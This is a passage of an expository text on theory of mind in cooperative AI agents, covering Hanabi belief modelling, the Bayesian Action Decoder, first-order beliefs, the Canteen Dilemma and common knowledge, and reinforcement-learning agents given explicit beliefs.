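Results also varied between programs. Full selected hints according to the action each was meant to prompt from the human, while Outer simply gave informative hints. Judged by counting, the cards people played had a similar risk of failing with both programs (38.5% with Full and 40.6% with Outer), but 14.4% actually failed with Full and 34.4% with Outer.

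### Grounded information and convention

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, define the grounded belief, which uses grounded information alone:

$$B_G(\tau\mid\tau^i)=\frac{P(\tau)\prod_t P(o_t^i\mid\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}P(\tau')\prod_t P(o_t^i\mid\tau')}$$

Here τ is a possible full history of the game, τⁱ is the part of it that player i has seen, and o is what that player observed at step t. The formula has no term for how likely the partner was to choose each action, so in the four-card game it ignores the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 and gives 2/3 after Bob's silence. Hu and colleagues use this belief to train agents that do not depend on conventions.

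In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) give a simple test for the grounded part of a hint: it would mean just as much coming from a player acting at random. This is very nearly right, but even a random player's hint reveals a little about the hand beyond its literal meaning. A hint must match at least one card, so a less varied hand allows fewer legal hints, and a random player is more likely to pick each one. In Fukushima and colleagues' simulations, this effect changed failure rates by 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points.

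A player can learn more than the rules imply without a convention. Alice may have noticed Bob's habits in earlier games and drawn conclusions from them without his knowing. His silence becomes a convention when he relies on it too, for example by staying silent to tell her not to play.

### Is this theory of mind?

Bob's silence is useful evidence because he can see Alice's card and would normally want her to play a 1. If she works out the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 from those facts, she is attributing both knowledge and a goal to him, which makes her model of him intentional in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's terms. According to *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*, Quesque and Rossetti proposed in 2020 that a theory-of-mind task must involve attributing mental states to someone else and must require participants to keep those states separate from their own. Alice's reasoning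 seems to meet both criteria, because she has to treat Bob as knowing something that she does not.

But Bayes' rule gives the same answer wherever the two probabilities come from. Alice might have counted how often Bob was silent in earlier games, without any idea why. The agent in the tiger game makes the same calculation when it hears a growl, using 85% and 15%, without assuming that the tiger means to communicate. A fixed rule can also exploit a partner's choices. Fukushima and colleagues tested a program that plays whichever card a hint points to. They paired it with a partner that hints playable cards, and its plays failed up to 15.5 percentage points less often than counting predicted.

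Researchers who study animals have the same dispute. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* holds that an animal does not need theory of mind if it has learned how others respond to different circumstances, or even if it can work out what it would have done in their place. By that strict standard, de Weerd and colleagues' first-order Sender would not qualify as having theory of mind, since it predicts the Receiver's response by working out what it would do in the Receiver's place.

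Changing what the partner can see is one way to settle the question for a particular agent. Suppose Alice learns that something blocked Bob's view of her card. If she relies only on how often he was silent in the past, she will still lower the probability that it is a 1 from 2/3 to 0.18. If she models what he knows, she will leave it at 2/3, because he could not have been responding to her card. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result from a related test of whether dogs use what they have learned about a barrier to judge what someone else can see.

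### The Bayesian Action Decoder

So far Alice has been given the probabilities of Bob's silence. In a real game she would need to know his policy. That policy may depend on how he expects her to interpret his actions, which depends on what she thinks his policy is. The Bayesian Action Decoder avoids this regress by starting from common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. From this, each player can calculate the same public belief, a probability distribution over all the hidden hands.

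The method then imagines a public agent that sees only what everyone sees. Before each move, this agent chooses a complete table that lists an action for everything the acting player might privately see. The acting player looks up what he actually sees and takes the listed action. The others know the table, so they can rule out every possibility for which it lists a different action:

$$P(f\mid u,B,\hat\pi)\;\propto\;\mathbb{1}[\hat\pi(f)=u]\;P(f\mid B)$$

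Here f is what the acting player privately sees, u is his action, B is the public belief and π̂ is the table. The middle term is 1 if the table lists u for f and 0 otherwise.

In the four-card game, the public probability that Alice holds a 1 starts at 1/2, because Bob's 2 is not public. Suppose the table has Bob speak if he sees a 1 and otherwise stay silent. If he stays silent, the public probability of a 1 falls to zero, leaving the 2 and the 3 equally likely. Alice can also see that Bob holds the 2, so she knows that she has the 3. Her probability of a 1 is zero instead of 0.18 because the table fixes Bob's action for each card he sees.

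The players all get the same table without announcing it, because they run the same network on the same public information with a shared random seed. This also helps in training, when agents have to try out different actions to learn but a partner can learn little from an action chosen at random. The Decoder varies the whole table rather than individual actions, so the partner always knows how to interpret the action.

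A two-player game of Hanabi begins with about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, too many to check one by one. Foerster and colleagues therefore keep separate probabilities for each card and estimate the effect of an action from samples of 3,000 hands in training and 20,000 in the final tests. The resulting beliefs were about 40% less uncertain about the actual cards than beliefs based only on hints and counting. They interpret this reduction as the share of information that the agents passed on by convention.

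In one of these conventions, a partner that received a "red" or "yellow" hint played its newest card next in over 80% of cases. Under the rules, such a hint identifies the red or yellow cards, but the partners also used it to point to the newest card, which could be any colour. A player who knew only the rules could not work out this second meaning.

The explicit calculation raised the average score only slightly. The Decoder averaged 24.17 points, against 23.92 for a conventional network that received the probabilities from counting but not the inferences from actions. These averages include the points scored in games that lost all three lives. The share of perfect games rose more, from 47.5% to 58.6%. The conventional network had a memory, so it may have learned to draw some of the same inferences without an explicit belief.

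Later methods outperformed the Decoder. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) reports further improvements from a simplified version, and then from a search method built on that version. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists a two-player score of 24.62 for a method that combines learning with search. The Decoder also has trouble with some very small games. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) reports that it cannot solve one of the games in the Tiny Hanabi Suite.

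Foerster and colleagues describe the Decoder's update as closely related to human theory of mind, because it involves inferring what a player must have seen to choose one action over another. But the agents share their partner's policy from the start, so they do not have to find out how he thinks. A stranger's policy is unknown, and a wrong guess can make the update fail completely. If the table has Bob speak no matter which card he sees, and he stays silent, Alice is left with no possible card. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes this problem with human partners, who sometimes make moves that the assumed policy never would, and replaces the exact update with a neural network trained to estimate the hidden cards.

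## Reasoning about what a partner believes

Like Alice, Bob has to work out which card he holds, and he will act on his own conclusion. In the four-card game (a deck of 1, 1, 2 and 3, with only the 1s playable), Alice can see that Bob holds the 2. Playing it would be a mistake, but he cannot see it and might think it is a 1. To judge how likely he is to play it, Alice needs a first-order belief, which gives probabilities for what Bob believes.

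### Rebuilding the partner's view

Bob counts the cards he cannot see, as Alice does. But he can see her card and she can't, so she does not know exactly which cards he is counting. Fuchs and colleagues solve this by having an agent imagine its own hand and then count from its partner's point of view. Alice does this as follows.

1. Imagine a hand she might hold, given the hints she has received and the cards she can see.
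2. Remove that hand from the cards Bob cannot see, because he would be looking at it.
3. Put Bob's own cards back among the cards he cannot see.
4. Count what remains, ruling out anything that contradicts the hints Bob has received. This gives the belief he would have if she held the imagined hand.
5. Repeat this for her other possible hands, and weight each result by the probability that she holds that hand.

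In the four-card game, Alice has only two cases to consider.

| Alice's card | Her probability for it | Cards Bob cannot see | His probabilities for 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1, 1, 2 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |

The second column shows Alice's zero-order belief. If she gets it wrong, her first-order belief will be wrong too. If she learns that she holds the 3, she also learns exactly what Bob thinks.

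Evidence about the world can change both a player's own belief and her belief about what her partner believes. In the two-player version of the tiger game, each player hears growls separately, with the same 85% accuracy as before. Suppose a player knows that her partner has no idea where the tiger is. Both listen, and she hears a growl from the left. She is now 85% sure that the tiger is there, so the probability that her partner also heard it on the left is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. She should therefore be 74.5% confident that he favours the left.

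Counting from Bob's seat gives only the belief of a partner who does nothing but count. The human pairs in the previous section evidently knew much more about their cards than they could have learned by counting. If Bob also draws conclusions from Alice's hints and silences, she needs to include those conclusions in step 4, which requires a model of how he interprets her.

### An average that Bob cannot believe

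Fuchs and colleagues combine the results into a single set of probabilities. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

$$\hat b_1^{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{C^i}P(C^i\mid H^i)\;\hat b_0^{\,j}(C^i)$$

Here Cⁱ is a hand that Alice might hold, P is its probability given her hints Hⁱ, and the last term is the belief Bob would have if she held it. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In the four-card game, the result is

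$$\tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right)+\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac13,0\right)=\left(\tfrac49,\tfrac13,\tfrac29\right)$$

Bob puts the probability of a 1 at either 1/3 or 2/3, depending on Alice's card, so he can never believe it is 4/9.

Suppose he plays his card whenever he thinks it is at least 60% likely to be a 1. If Alice holds the 3, which has a 1/3 chance, he is 67% confident and plays the 2. If the team loses 3 points for a misplay and 0.5 for a warning, silence loses an average of 1 point, so Alice should warn him. If she used only his average confidence, 44%, she would predict that he won't play and see no reason to warn him.

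Fuchs and colleagues also describe a shortcut, which they used in their experiments. The agent assumes that it holds its single most likely hand and works out the partner's belief from that. They suggest that people may do something similar. The shortcut also took less computation than considering many hands, and considering only a few gave unreliable estimates. In the four-card game, it leads to the same mistake as averaging. Alice's most likely card is a 1, so she assumes that Bob's probability is 1/3 and again expects him not to play.

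With a full Hanabi hand, even the most likely hand may be very unlikely. In the five-card example from the previous section, its probability is 2/225, or less than 1%, and 35 other hands are equally likely. If Alice guesses her hand wrong, the error in her estimate of Bob's beliefs is usually smaller than in the four-card game, because a single card in her hand barely changes Bob's probabilities when several copies remain. A wrong guess matters more if she might hold the last copy of a card he thinks he could have.

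Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe two first-order beliefs that have the same average but predict different behaviour. In the first, a player knows that her partner puts the probability of the tiger being on the left at exactly 1/2. In the second, she has no idea what he thinks and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With one move left, the partner in the first case will certainly listen. In the second, there is a 10% chance that he will open the left door and a 10% chance that he will open the right one, because he might already be more than 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other door.

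A full first-order belief is therefore a probability distribution over the partner's possible beliefs. Alice assigns probability 2/3 to Bob's belief being (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and 1/3 to it being (2/3, 1/3, 0). The average of these gives Bob's expected confidence that he holds a 1, but not whether his actual confidence passes the threshold on which his decision depends.

Alice does not always need to track each of her partner's possible beliefs separately. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) groups partner models that lead to the same behaviour and adds up their probabilities. The paper states that this leaves the solution unchanged. With one move left in the tiger game, for instance, three groups are enough, one for each action the partner might take.

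### Predicted actions, lines of sight and the curse of knowledge

An agent could try to predict what Bob will do without considering his beliefs, which may seem simpler if only behaviour matters. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the behaviour of agents looking for objects that sometimes swapped places. If a swap happened outside an agent's field of view, the agent carried on as before, as someone with a false belief would. The network could predict the agents' behaviour, but it had no way to report what they believed.

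Predicting a partner's action may not be enough to choose a hint. Suppose Bob holds a playable red 2 and Alice predicts that he won't play it. He may know that the card is red but not that it is a 2, or he may know that it is a 2 but not that it is red. Alice's prediction is the same either way, but Bob needs a different hint in each case. If Alice represents what he believes, she can also work out how he would respond to information he doesn't have yet.

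An agent can also learn to act on what another agent sees without reasoning about what it believes. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) describes a task based on experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. The learning agent gained 1,000 points for eating food that a dominant agent could not see and lost 1,000 for eating food that it could. After 20 million training steps, the best version took the food in 93% of the cases where the dominant agent could not see it and left it in 99% of the cases where the dominant agent could. It could do this by combining the food's position with the dominant agent's position and direction. The dominant agent did not move or learn, and it had no beliefs for the learning agent to track.

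In psychology, level 1 perspective taking is the ability to tell what someone else can see. Labash and colleagues proposed "level 0" for their own agents because children and chimpanzees, unlike the agents, pass such tests without thousands of practice rounds. *Canine perspective-taking* describes level 2 as also understanding how something looks from another position, and treats the false-belief test as a further step. Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, discuss evidence that children track who has had access to information before they track beliefs that may be false.

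In Hanabi, the rules determine who can see which cards. Alice needs this information for steps 2 and 3, but she still has to work out what Bob concludes from what he sees. Bob's conclusions can also be wrong. In the finesse described earlier, a player sees everything the rules allow but still mistakes his red 2 for a white 2.

Alice could also wrongly assume that Bob knows what she knows. She can see that his card is the 2. If she assumes he knows this too, she will conclude that he won't play it by mistake. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what someone else believes.

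In 2007, Birch and Bloom tested whether adults' own knowledge affects their judgments of what someone else believes. In their story, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Those who knew that the violin was in the red container gave that container 34% on average, while those who knew only that the violin had been moved gave the red container 23%.

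The effect appears to be much smaller than this suggests. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the test in seven larger experiments and estimated a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.469 in the original. Children may be more susceptible. According to *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, young children pass a false-belief test as often as older ones when they do not have to overcome the curse of knowledge. If so, some three-year-olds who fail the standard test may understand false beliefs but be unable to ignore what they themselves know.

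Language models can have a severe form of the same problem. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models play characters who could not hear or understand a conversation that appeared in the model's input. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang measured how much more often replies mentioned the fact from their own version than the fact from the other version. Across eleven open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points when the character did not know the language being spoken and 72 points when the character could not hear the speech.

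Most of these models answered correctly when asked what the character could perceive, but leaked the secret in the same scenes. Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked it in the main test. The format of the input had large effects. In one set of scenes, changing only the layout of the scene data raised the difference for Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 96 points. Giving the model only what the character could observe stopped the leak, but this amounts to carrying out steps 2 and 3 for the model.

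### When the partner's belief changes the right move

A first-order belief is useful when the right action in a given physical state depends on what the partner believes. For example, warning Bob about his red 5 would waste a token if he already knew about the card.

A task in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) isolates this condition. Two players, one playing a tailor and the other a surgeon, must choose the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" without communicating. If both know who the other is, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both occupations. In another version, the only change is that the surgeon does not know who the partner is, and the tailor knows this. The tailor should then expect the surgeon to choose "scalpel", and should choose it too.

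The finesse also depends on a partner knowing how a teammate chooses hints. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) analyse a simplified version in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*. Player *a* points out player *c*'s 2 only if player *b*, who moves in between, has a 1. Otherwise, *a* tells *b* that she has no 1. If *b* knows this strategy, she can infer from the hint about the 2 that she has a 1. But *a* can rely on this only if he knows that she knows it. If he is unsure, the hint may be a bad risk even though it would have worked.

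In other situations, modelling beliefs adds nothing. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared a player who models her partner's beliefs in the tiger game with one who treats the partner as noise. With one move left, both could expect the same reward, because the partner could affect them only by causing the tiger to move before a later turn, and no later turn remained. With two moves left, the player who modelled beliefs did better, but only because she accounted for how many moves her partner had left. Tracking his beliefs began to help with three moves left.

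Even where the partner's belief matters, acting on a poor estimate of it can be worse than ignoring it. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, calculate how accurate an inference has to be. If acting on a correct inference gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses ℓ, the break-even accuracy is

$$a^*=\frac{\ell}{1+\ell}$$

If an agent could lose as much from a wrong inference as it could gain from a right one, its inferences need to be right more than half the time. If it could lose four times as much as it could gain, they need to be right more than 80% of the time. Both figures come from a simple formula, which assumes that the effects of separate inferences add together. In experiments with task assignment, a foraging game and Hanabi, Beaumaster and Schrater found that the required accuracy rose with the loss from a mistake.

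Having several teammates make the same inference may give little protection against error. GPT-5.4-mini misread a teammate 32% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11% of the time. But the chance that three copies of a model would all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 would have been 0.15%. These shared errors did extra harm in Hanabi, because one player could not make up for another's misreading.

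### Could a policy do without beliefs?

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that Alice needs to represent what Bob believes. Suppose she chooses the best action in the following way:

$$a^*(h)=\arg\max_a\sum_{s,b}P(s,b\mid h)\,U(s,b,a)$$

Here h is everything she has observed, s is the state of the world, b is Bob's belief and U is the reward she expects from action a. Once she has computed the sum, her choice depends only on h. A table that lists the right action for every h would therefore produce the same play without mentioning Bob's beliefs, and a neural network can learn an approximation of such a table from rewards. If Bob's habits stay fixed, a player using the table would score the same with him as one who reasons about his beliefs. In Hanabi, much of h is public, so one rule in the table might simply be to warn a partner about a red 5 if nobody has told him about it yet.

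The two kinds of player can act differently when their partner changes. In the four-card game, Alice should warn the Bob who plays at 60% confidence. A new partner who plays only at 70% will never play the 2, because he is at most 67% confident that it is a 1, so the warning is wasted on him. If Alice learned her policy with the old partner, she will keep giving the warning. An Alice who represents her partner's beliefs separately from his rule for acting on them can keep her first-order belief and change only the threshold.

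False beliefs can also distinguish a policy that relies only on the game's public history from a player who tracks a partner's beliefs. Suppose someone told Bob about his red 5, but Alice noticed that he was not listening. The public history is the same as if he had heard, so the policy will treat him as informed, while a player who tracks his beliefs will realise that he still needs the warning.

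These cases do not settle the question for every agent. Alice has to notice that the new partner is more cautious, and a wrong model of him could make her play worse than she would with the fixed policy. A network trained with enough cautious, bold and inattentive partners might also learn to handle them without a separate representation of beliefs. Success with a partner or situation unlike those in training is better evidence of first-order belief than a high score with a familiar partner, but researchers may also need to examine the network itself.

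### Where first-order reasoning runs out

Knowing what a partner believes is sometimes not enough, because the partner's choice depends on what they think the other player believes. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) designed a game called the Canteen Dilemma around this problem. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, at times between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. Both want to meet in the canteen, but can only do so if both arrive before 9:00. Otherwise, both should go to their offices. The worst result is for one to go to the canteen and the other to the office.

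Suppose Alice arrives at one of the following times.

| Alice's arrival | What she knows | What she cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 8:50 | She is in time | Bob arrives at 9:00, too late |
| 8:40 | Both are in time | Bob arrives at 8:50 and thinks she may be late |
| 8:30 | Both are in time, and Bob knows it | Bob arrives at 8:40 and thinks she may fear that he is late |

If both players go to the canteen whenever they know that both are in time, they will go at 8:40 but not at 8:50, so they fail to meet when one arrives at 8:40 and the other at 8:50. If they use first-order reasoning and go only when they also know that the *other* player knows this, they will go at 8:30 but not at 8:40, and the failure moves ten minutes earlier. Each further order of reasoning moves it earlier again but doesn't remove it. The only strategy that never fails is for both players always to go to their offices,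 even at 8:10.

Bolander and colleagues tested 802 people. The 680 recruited online began with a $10 bonus and played up to ten rounds, losing money according to the result and their confidence. At the highest confidence, meeting in the canteen cost one cent, going to separate offices cost two, and failing to coordinate cost $9.21. A pair that chose the offices with the highest confidence in all ten rounds would have kept $9.80 each, but the actual average was $2.36. In all three groups, about half the players chose the canteen at 8:50, and they did not learn to avoid the problem over repeated rounds.

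Going to the canteen early was not necessarily a reasoning error. Nearly everyone else did so, so a player who arrived at 8:20 had good reason to expect company. The safest strategy also depends on both players using it, and they could not agree on it in advance. With these arrival times, a pair does better on average by always going to the canteen before 9:00 if failing to coordinate costs less than four times what they gain by meeting there instead of going to their offices. In the experiment, it cost over 900 times as much.

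The answers people gave afterwards are better evidence of confusion. When asked what arrival time they could have agreed on as safe for the canteen, fewer than 4% correctly said there was none. 89% said that after an 8:10 arrival it would be common knowledge that both players were in time, though some may have meant "common knowledge" only in the everyday sense.

In the technical sense, common knowledge requires an endless chain of knowing what others know. If the chain stops after a finite number of steps, the fact is only shared knowledge to that depth. Arriving earlier increases the depth but never makes the chain endless. Messages that can get lost have the same problem. Bolander and colleagues describe two hikers who want to agree by text to turn back from a storm. The sender needs a confirmation, the person who confirms needs to know that it arrived, and no finite number of messages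 can guarantee that they will meet.

A public event can create common knowledge, which private messages cannot do. When the child calls out that the emperor has no clothes, everyone hears it and can tell that everyone else has heard it too. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) argues that large groups can also build up common ground through repeated interactions, which would explain how finite minds manage without working through an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. People may also need less than full certainty. *Community by Design* (2025) calls literal common knowledge an "absurdly stringent condition" and uses an approximation called *p*-common belief, which requires everyone to believe a fact with probability at least *p*, to believe with at least that probability that everyone else does, and so on. In the Canteen Dilemma, players who both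 arrive before 9:00 meet this standard for *p* = 1/2 but not for anything higher, because a player who arrives at 8:50 thinks the other has only an even chance of arriving before 9:00.

Agents can also have the same information without realising it. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same background stories for a clue-giving game. They used the stories well when told that the other model had them too, but otherwise showed little sign of working this out, although both could remember the previous three rounds.

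Hanabi avoids part of the problem because hints, plays and discards are public. When Alice tells Bob about a red card, both see the hint, and each knows that the other saw it. But the rules do not make their strategies public. Sierra Miranda and Studer consider two agents who hold the numbers 0 and 1 and know each other's numbers. One agent chooses the smaller number without announcing it. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that this choice is common knowledge if and only if the agent's strategy is common knowledge. Partners who train together can have common knowledge of their strategy. Strangers playing Hanabi know that they have seen the same hint, but they may not know whether they interpret it the same way.

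## Giving reinforcement-learning agents explicit beliefs of each order

A reinforcement-learning policy does not need the explicit arithmetic that Alice has used, but researchers have added beliefs to such policies in three ways. Some calculate a belief and give it to the policy as input, others also train the network to predict hidden facts, and others add a bonus to the game's reward that depends on what a player believes.

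### Belief vectors in Hanabi

In an early attempt in Hanabi, Fuchs and colleagues combined belief inputs with a bonus. The Rainbow algorithm's input normally includes what the hints have revealed about each card, and they replaced that part with probabilities from counting. Their zero-order agent receives only the probabilities for its own hand, while their first-order agent also receives its estimate of its partners' beliefs. Since there are 25 kinds of card, a belief about a five-card hand takes 125 numbers.

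These numbers contain no new evidence, because the discards, the stacks and the hints are all public. A network could in principle learn to count them, but it would have only 100 million moves to learn from. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, the announcement of the standard Hanabi software, describes that budget as modest. It was enough to train a 15-point agent on a single graphics processor in about 16 hours.

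The bonus pays an agent for moving its partner's estimated belief towards the partner's true hand. In outline, the agent's total reward for a move is

$$r=r_{\text{game}}+\beta\left[D\big(\hat b_{\text{before}},C^{j}\big)-D\big(\hat b_{\text{after}},C^{j}\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary reward from the game. Cʲ is partner j's actual hand, which the acting agent can see. The two b̂ terms are the agent's estimates of what the partner believes about that hand before and after the move, and D is the distance between a belief and the truth. The bracket is positive when the move leaves the partner better informed. The weight β sets how much this counts relative to the game reward.

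In the four-card game, Alice's averaged estimate of Bob's belief assigns a probability of 1/3 to the card he actually holds, a 2. Suppose D is one minus the probability that a belief assigns to the true card. D starts at 2/3 and falls to zero if Alice tells Bob what he has, so she earns a bonus of 2β/3. With β = 2, the bonus is 1.33, slightly more than the one point for playing a card. With β = 25, it is 16.7, and an agent would have little incentive to score points.

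Fuchs and colleagues tested weights of 0, 2, 7 and 25, and 2 worked best. They report that performance collapses above 10, though the only weight they tested above 10 was 25.

Because the estimate behind the bonus comes from counting, the bonus rewards grounded information but not what a partner would infer from a convention. In the finesse described earlier, Player 0 would earn something for telling Player 2 about his 2, but nothing for the more valuable message, which tells Player 1 that the red 1 is in her own hand.

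### What the scores show

The agents played in self-play and reached the following average scores.

| Players | Rainbow | Zero-order agent | First-order agent | First-order minus zero-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.64 | 21.55 | 21.43 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 18.71 | 19.78 | 19.76 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 18.00 | 17.40 | 19.13 | +1.73 |
| 5 | 15.26 | 18.87 | 18.49 | −0.38 |

The first-order agent beat Rainbow at every table size, but it clearly beat the zero-order agent only with four players. The zero-order agent did worse with four players than with five, and worse than Rainbow, so the gap may partly reflect poor training rather than the lack of a belief about partners.

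The meaning of the table's last column also depends on whether the zero-order agent received the bonus, which Fuchs and colleagues don't state explicitly. If it did, its training used an estimate of its partners' beliefs even though its input did not include that estimate, and the column measures only the effect of the first-order input. If it did not, the column combines the effects of the input and the bonus.

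With β set to zero, which removes the bonus, agents with first-order beliefs in their input did not beat the Rainbow baseline. If the zero-order agent had no bonus either, adding a partner's beliefs to its input must have cancelled the benefit of its own probabilities. That could happen, since a larger input can take longer to learn from, but it is simpler to suppose that both agents had the bonus.

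The comparison with Rainbow also has weaknesses. Fuchs and colleagues took Rainbow's scores from Bard and colleagues rather than retraining it. The largest gain came with five players, where Rainbow was known to be weak. More training could also close the gap. The conventional learner with no belief module averaged 22.73 points with two players, more than any agent in the table, after practising on 20 billion moves.

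Every agent played with partners from its own training, so the scores don't measure how well the agents play with unfamiliar partners. In a 2025 version of their work on Yōkai, Ruhdorfer and colleagues also found that belief modelling improved performance, but the agents could not work well with unseen partners, and their beliefs became inaccurate in longer games.

### A table of who knows what

In Hanabi, a partner's belief is a set of probabilities. Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022), in *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, designed a simpler case in which an agent either knows a piece of information or doesn't. Three or four agents move around a grid, and each starts out knowing a few of the pieces. On every turn, an agent can speak one piece it knows, and only agents in neighbouring cells hear it. All agents can see the whole grid, so those out of earshot can tell that two others are talking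 but not what they are saying.

Agents earn reward by spreading and collecting information. An agent that has collected everything can visit its own "recharge base" for a larger reward, and it then forgets what it learned from others. The benefit of walking over to a teammate therefore depends on what that teammate knows now.

Each agent keeps a table K, in which the entry for piece i and agent j is true if it believes that j knows i. It updates the table by a fixed rule:

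$$K^{t}_{ij}=\big(F_{ij}\lor S_{ij}\lor K^{t-1}_{ij}\big)\land\lnot\big(B_j\land E_j\big)$$

In words, j knows i if j started with it (F), has just heard it (S) or knew it a turn ago, unless j is standing on its base (B) and is entitled to use it (E). The policy receives the table as input. The agents learn only from the game's reward, without training on correct tables.

S is the difficult part because it includes conversations out of earshot. Sclar and colleagues tried three ways of handling these conversations. One assumes that the speakers shared no information. Another assumes that each speaker chose the piece of information that the fewest listeners knew. A third uses a small neural network to estimate the probability of each piece.

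The best of these versions scored 42% more than an agent with a general-purpose memory, averaged over twelve combinations of grid size, team size and number of pieces. The learned estimator contributed little to this gain, and in some settings it did much worse than the two fixed assumptions. The gain cannot all be credited to first-order belief, because the table also has a column for the agent itself. This column gives the agent a reliable record of its own knowledge, which an agent with a general-purpose memory has to learn to keep.

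Sclar and colleagues also trained agents that received everyone's true knowledge. These agents did better than the best table-keeping agents in eleven of the twelve settings. With four agents and four pieces on the small grid, for example, they averaged 70, while the best table-keeping agents averaged 40. But in the largest setting they averaged only 33, while a hand-written routine that gathers everyone in the middle of the grid averaged 99, so they lacked a good plan for using what they knew.

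The same difficulty appears in a test designed to isolate reasoning about others. In this test, an agent should walk to the right only if it assumes that two teammates made the best use of a conversation it could not hear. On the small grid, the version of the agent that makes this assumption passed 25% of the time, and no other version passed more than 8% of the time. The agents given everyone's true knowledge never passed.

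### Prediction as an extra exercise

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason for not feeding explicit beliefs to a policy. If Alice's action depends on her belief, Bob has to estimate that belief to interpret her action. If his policy takes that estimate as input, Alice has to estimate his estimate, and so on, which soon requires too much computation. Fuchs and colleagues avoid this regress by stopping at order 1 and assuming that partners only count cards, while the Bayesian Action Decoder avoids it by using a public belief. Hu and Foerster instead use a network with memory and let it form whatever internal summary of the game helps it play.

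Like the Decoder, their method must handle random exploration, which makes a partner's actions harder to interpret during training. Suppose that in the four-card game Bob's best policy is to speak if Alice holds a 1 and stay silent if she holds the 3, but in training he picks between the two at random a fifth of the time. He then stays silent with probability 0.1 if she holds a 1 and 0.9 if she holds the 3, the same probabilities used earlier. His silence therefore lowers her probability of holding a 1 only to 0.18, whereas without the random choices it would fall to zero.

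Hu and Foerster solve this by showing Alice, during training, both what Bob did and what he would have done without the randomness. After training, Bob no longer acts at random, so his visible action is enough. To help the network learn to use this information, they can also train it to predict hidden facts about the game from what it has observed so far. The correct answers come from the training program, which has access to the location of every card.

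This exercise trains the agent in zero-order prediction, although doing well at it may require some sense of how the partner chooses actions. The method set new records for learned agents in games with two to five players, but those records are not evidence that prediction improved performance, because the exercise is an optional part of the method.

*ToM2C* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) makes predictions about teammates a permanent part of the agent. In its main task, four cameras turn to keep as many of five moving targets in view as possible, with obstacles in the way.

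1. It estimates which targets every other camera can see, using that camera's position and direction.
2. It predicts which targets the other camera will choose to follow.
3. It decides whom to contact, and sends each of those cameras its prediction of what that camera will choose.
4. It chooses its own targets, taking into account what it has seen, inferred and received.

During training, the program corrects the cameras' predictions about their teammates using each teammate's actual field of view and choice of targets. It alternates between training the predictions and training the policy, because each affects the other and both could otherwise keep shifting in response. After training, the cameras have only their own observations and messages.

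Wang and colleagues report that their agents scored 75, compared with 66 to 71 for four other learning methods and 80 for a search program that could see everything. The agents were trained only with four cameras and five targets, but their scores stayed close to the search program's with two to ten of each. In a second task, where agents spread out to occupy landmarks, a competing method with a central coordinator did slightly better.

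Removing the predictions lowered the camera score more than removing the messages did. Wang and colleagues conclude that the predictions are the main source of the gain, but the messages were built from the predictions, so removing the predictions damaged the messages too. The predictions also fall short of first-order beliefs. The network estimates what a teammate can see, which is level 1 perspective taking, and what the teammate will do, but it cannot represent a camera's false belief about where a target is.

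All the cameras share one prediction network, so they are likely to share its mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater show that shared mistakes can help or harm a team. Suppose two agents each read a teammate correctly 80% of the time. If the team fails whenever either agent is wrong, it fails 36% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% when they always err together. If it fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with shared ones. The team's failure rate therefore depends on more than each agent's accuracy. In Beaumaster and Schrater's own task-assignment tests, an accuracy threshold would have rejected trained classifiers that helped in 33 of 35 combinations of classifier and cost of error.

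### A reward for knowing what others believe

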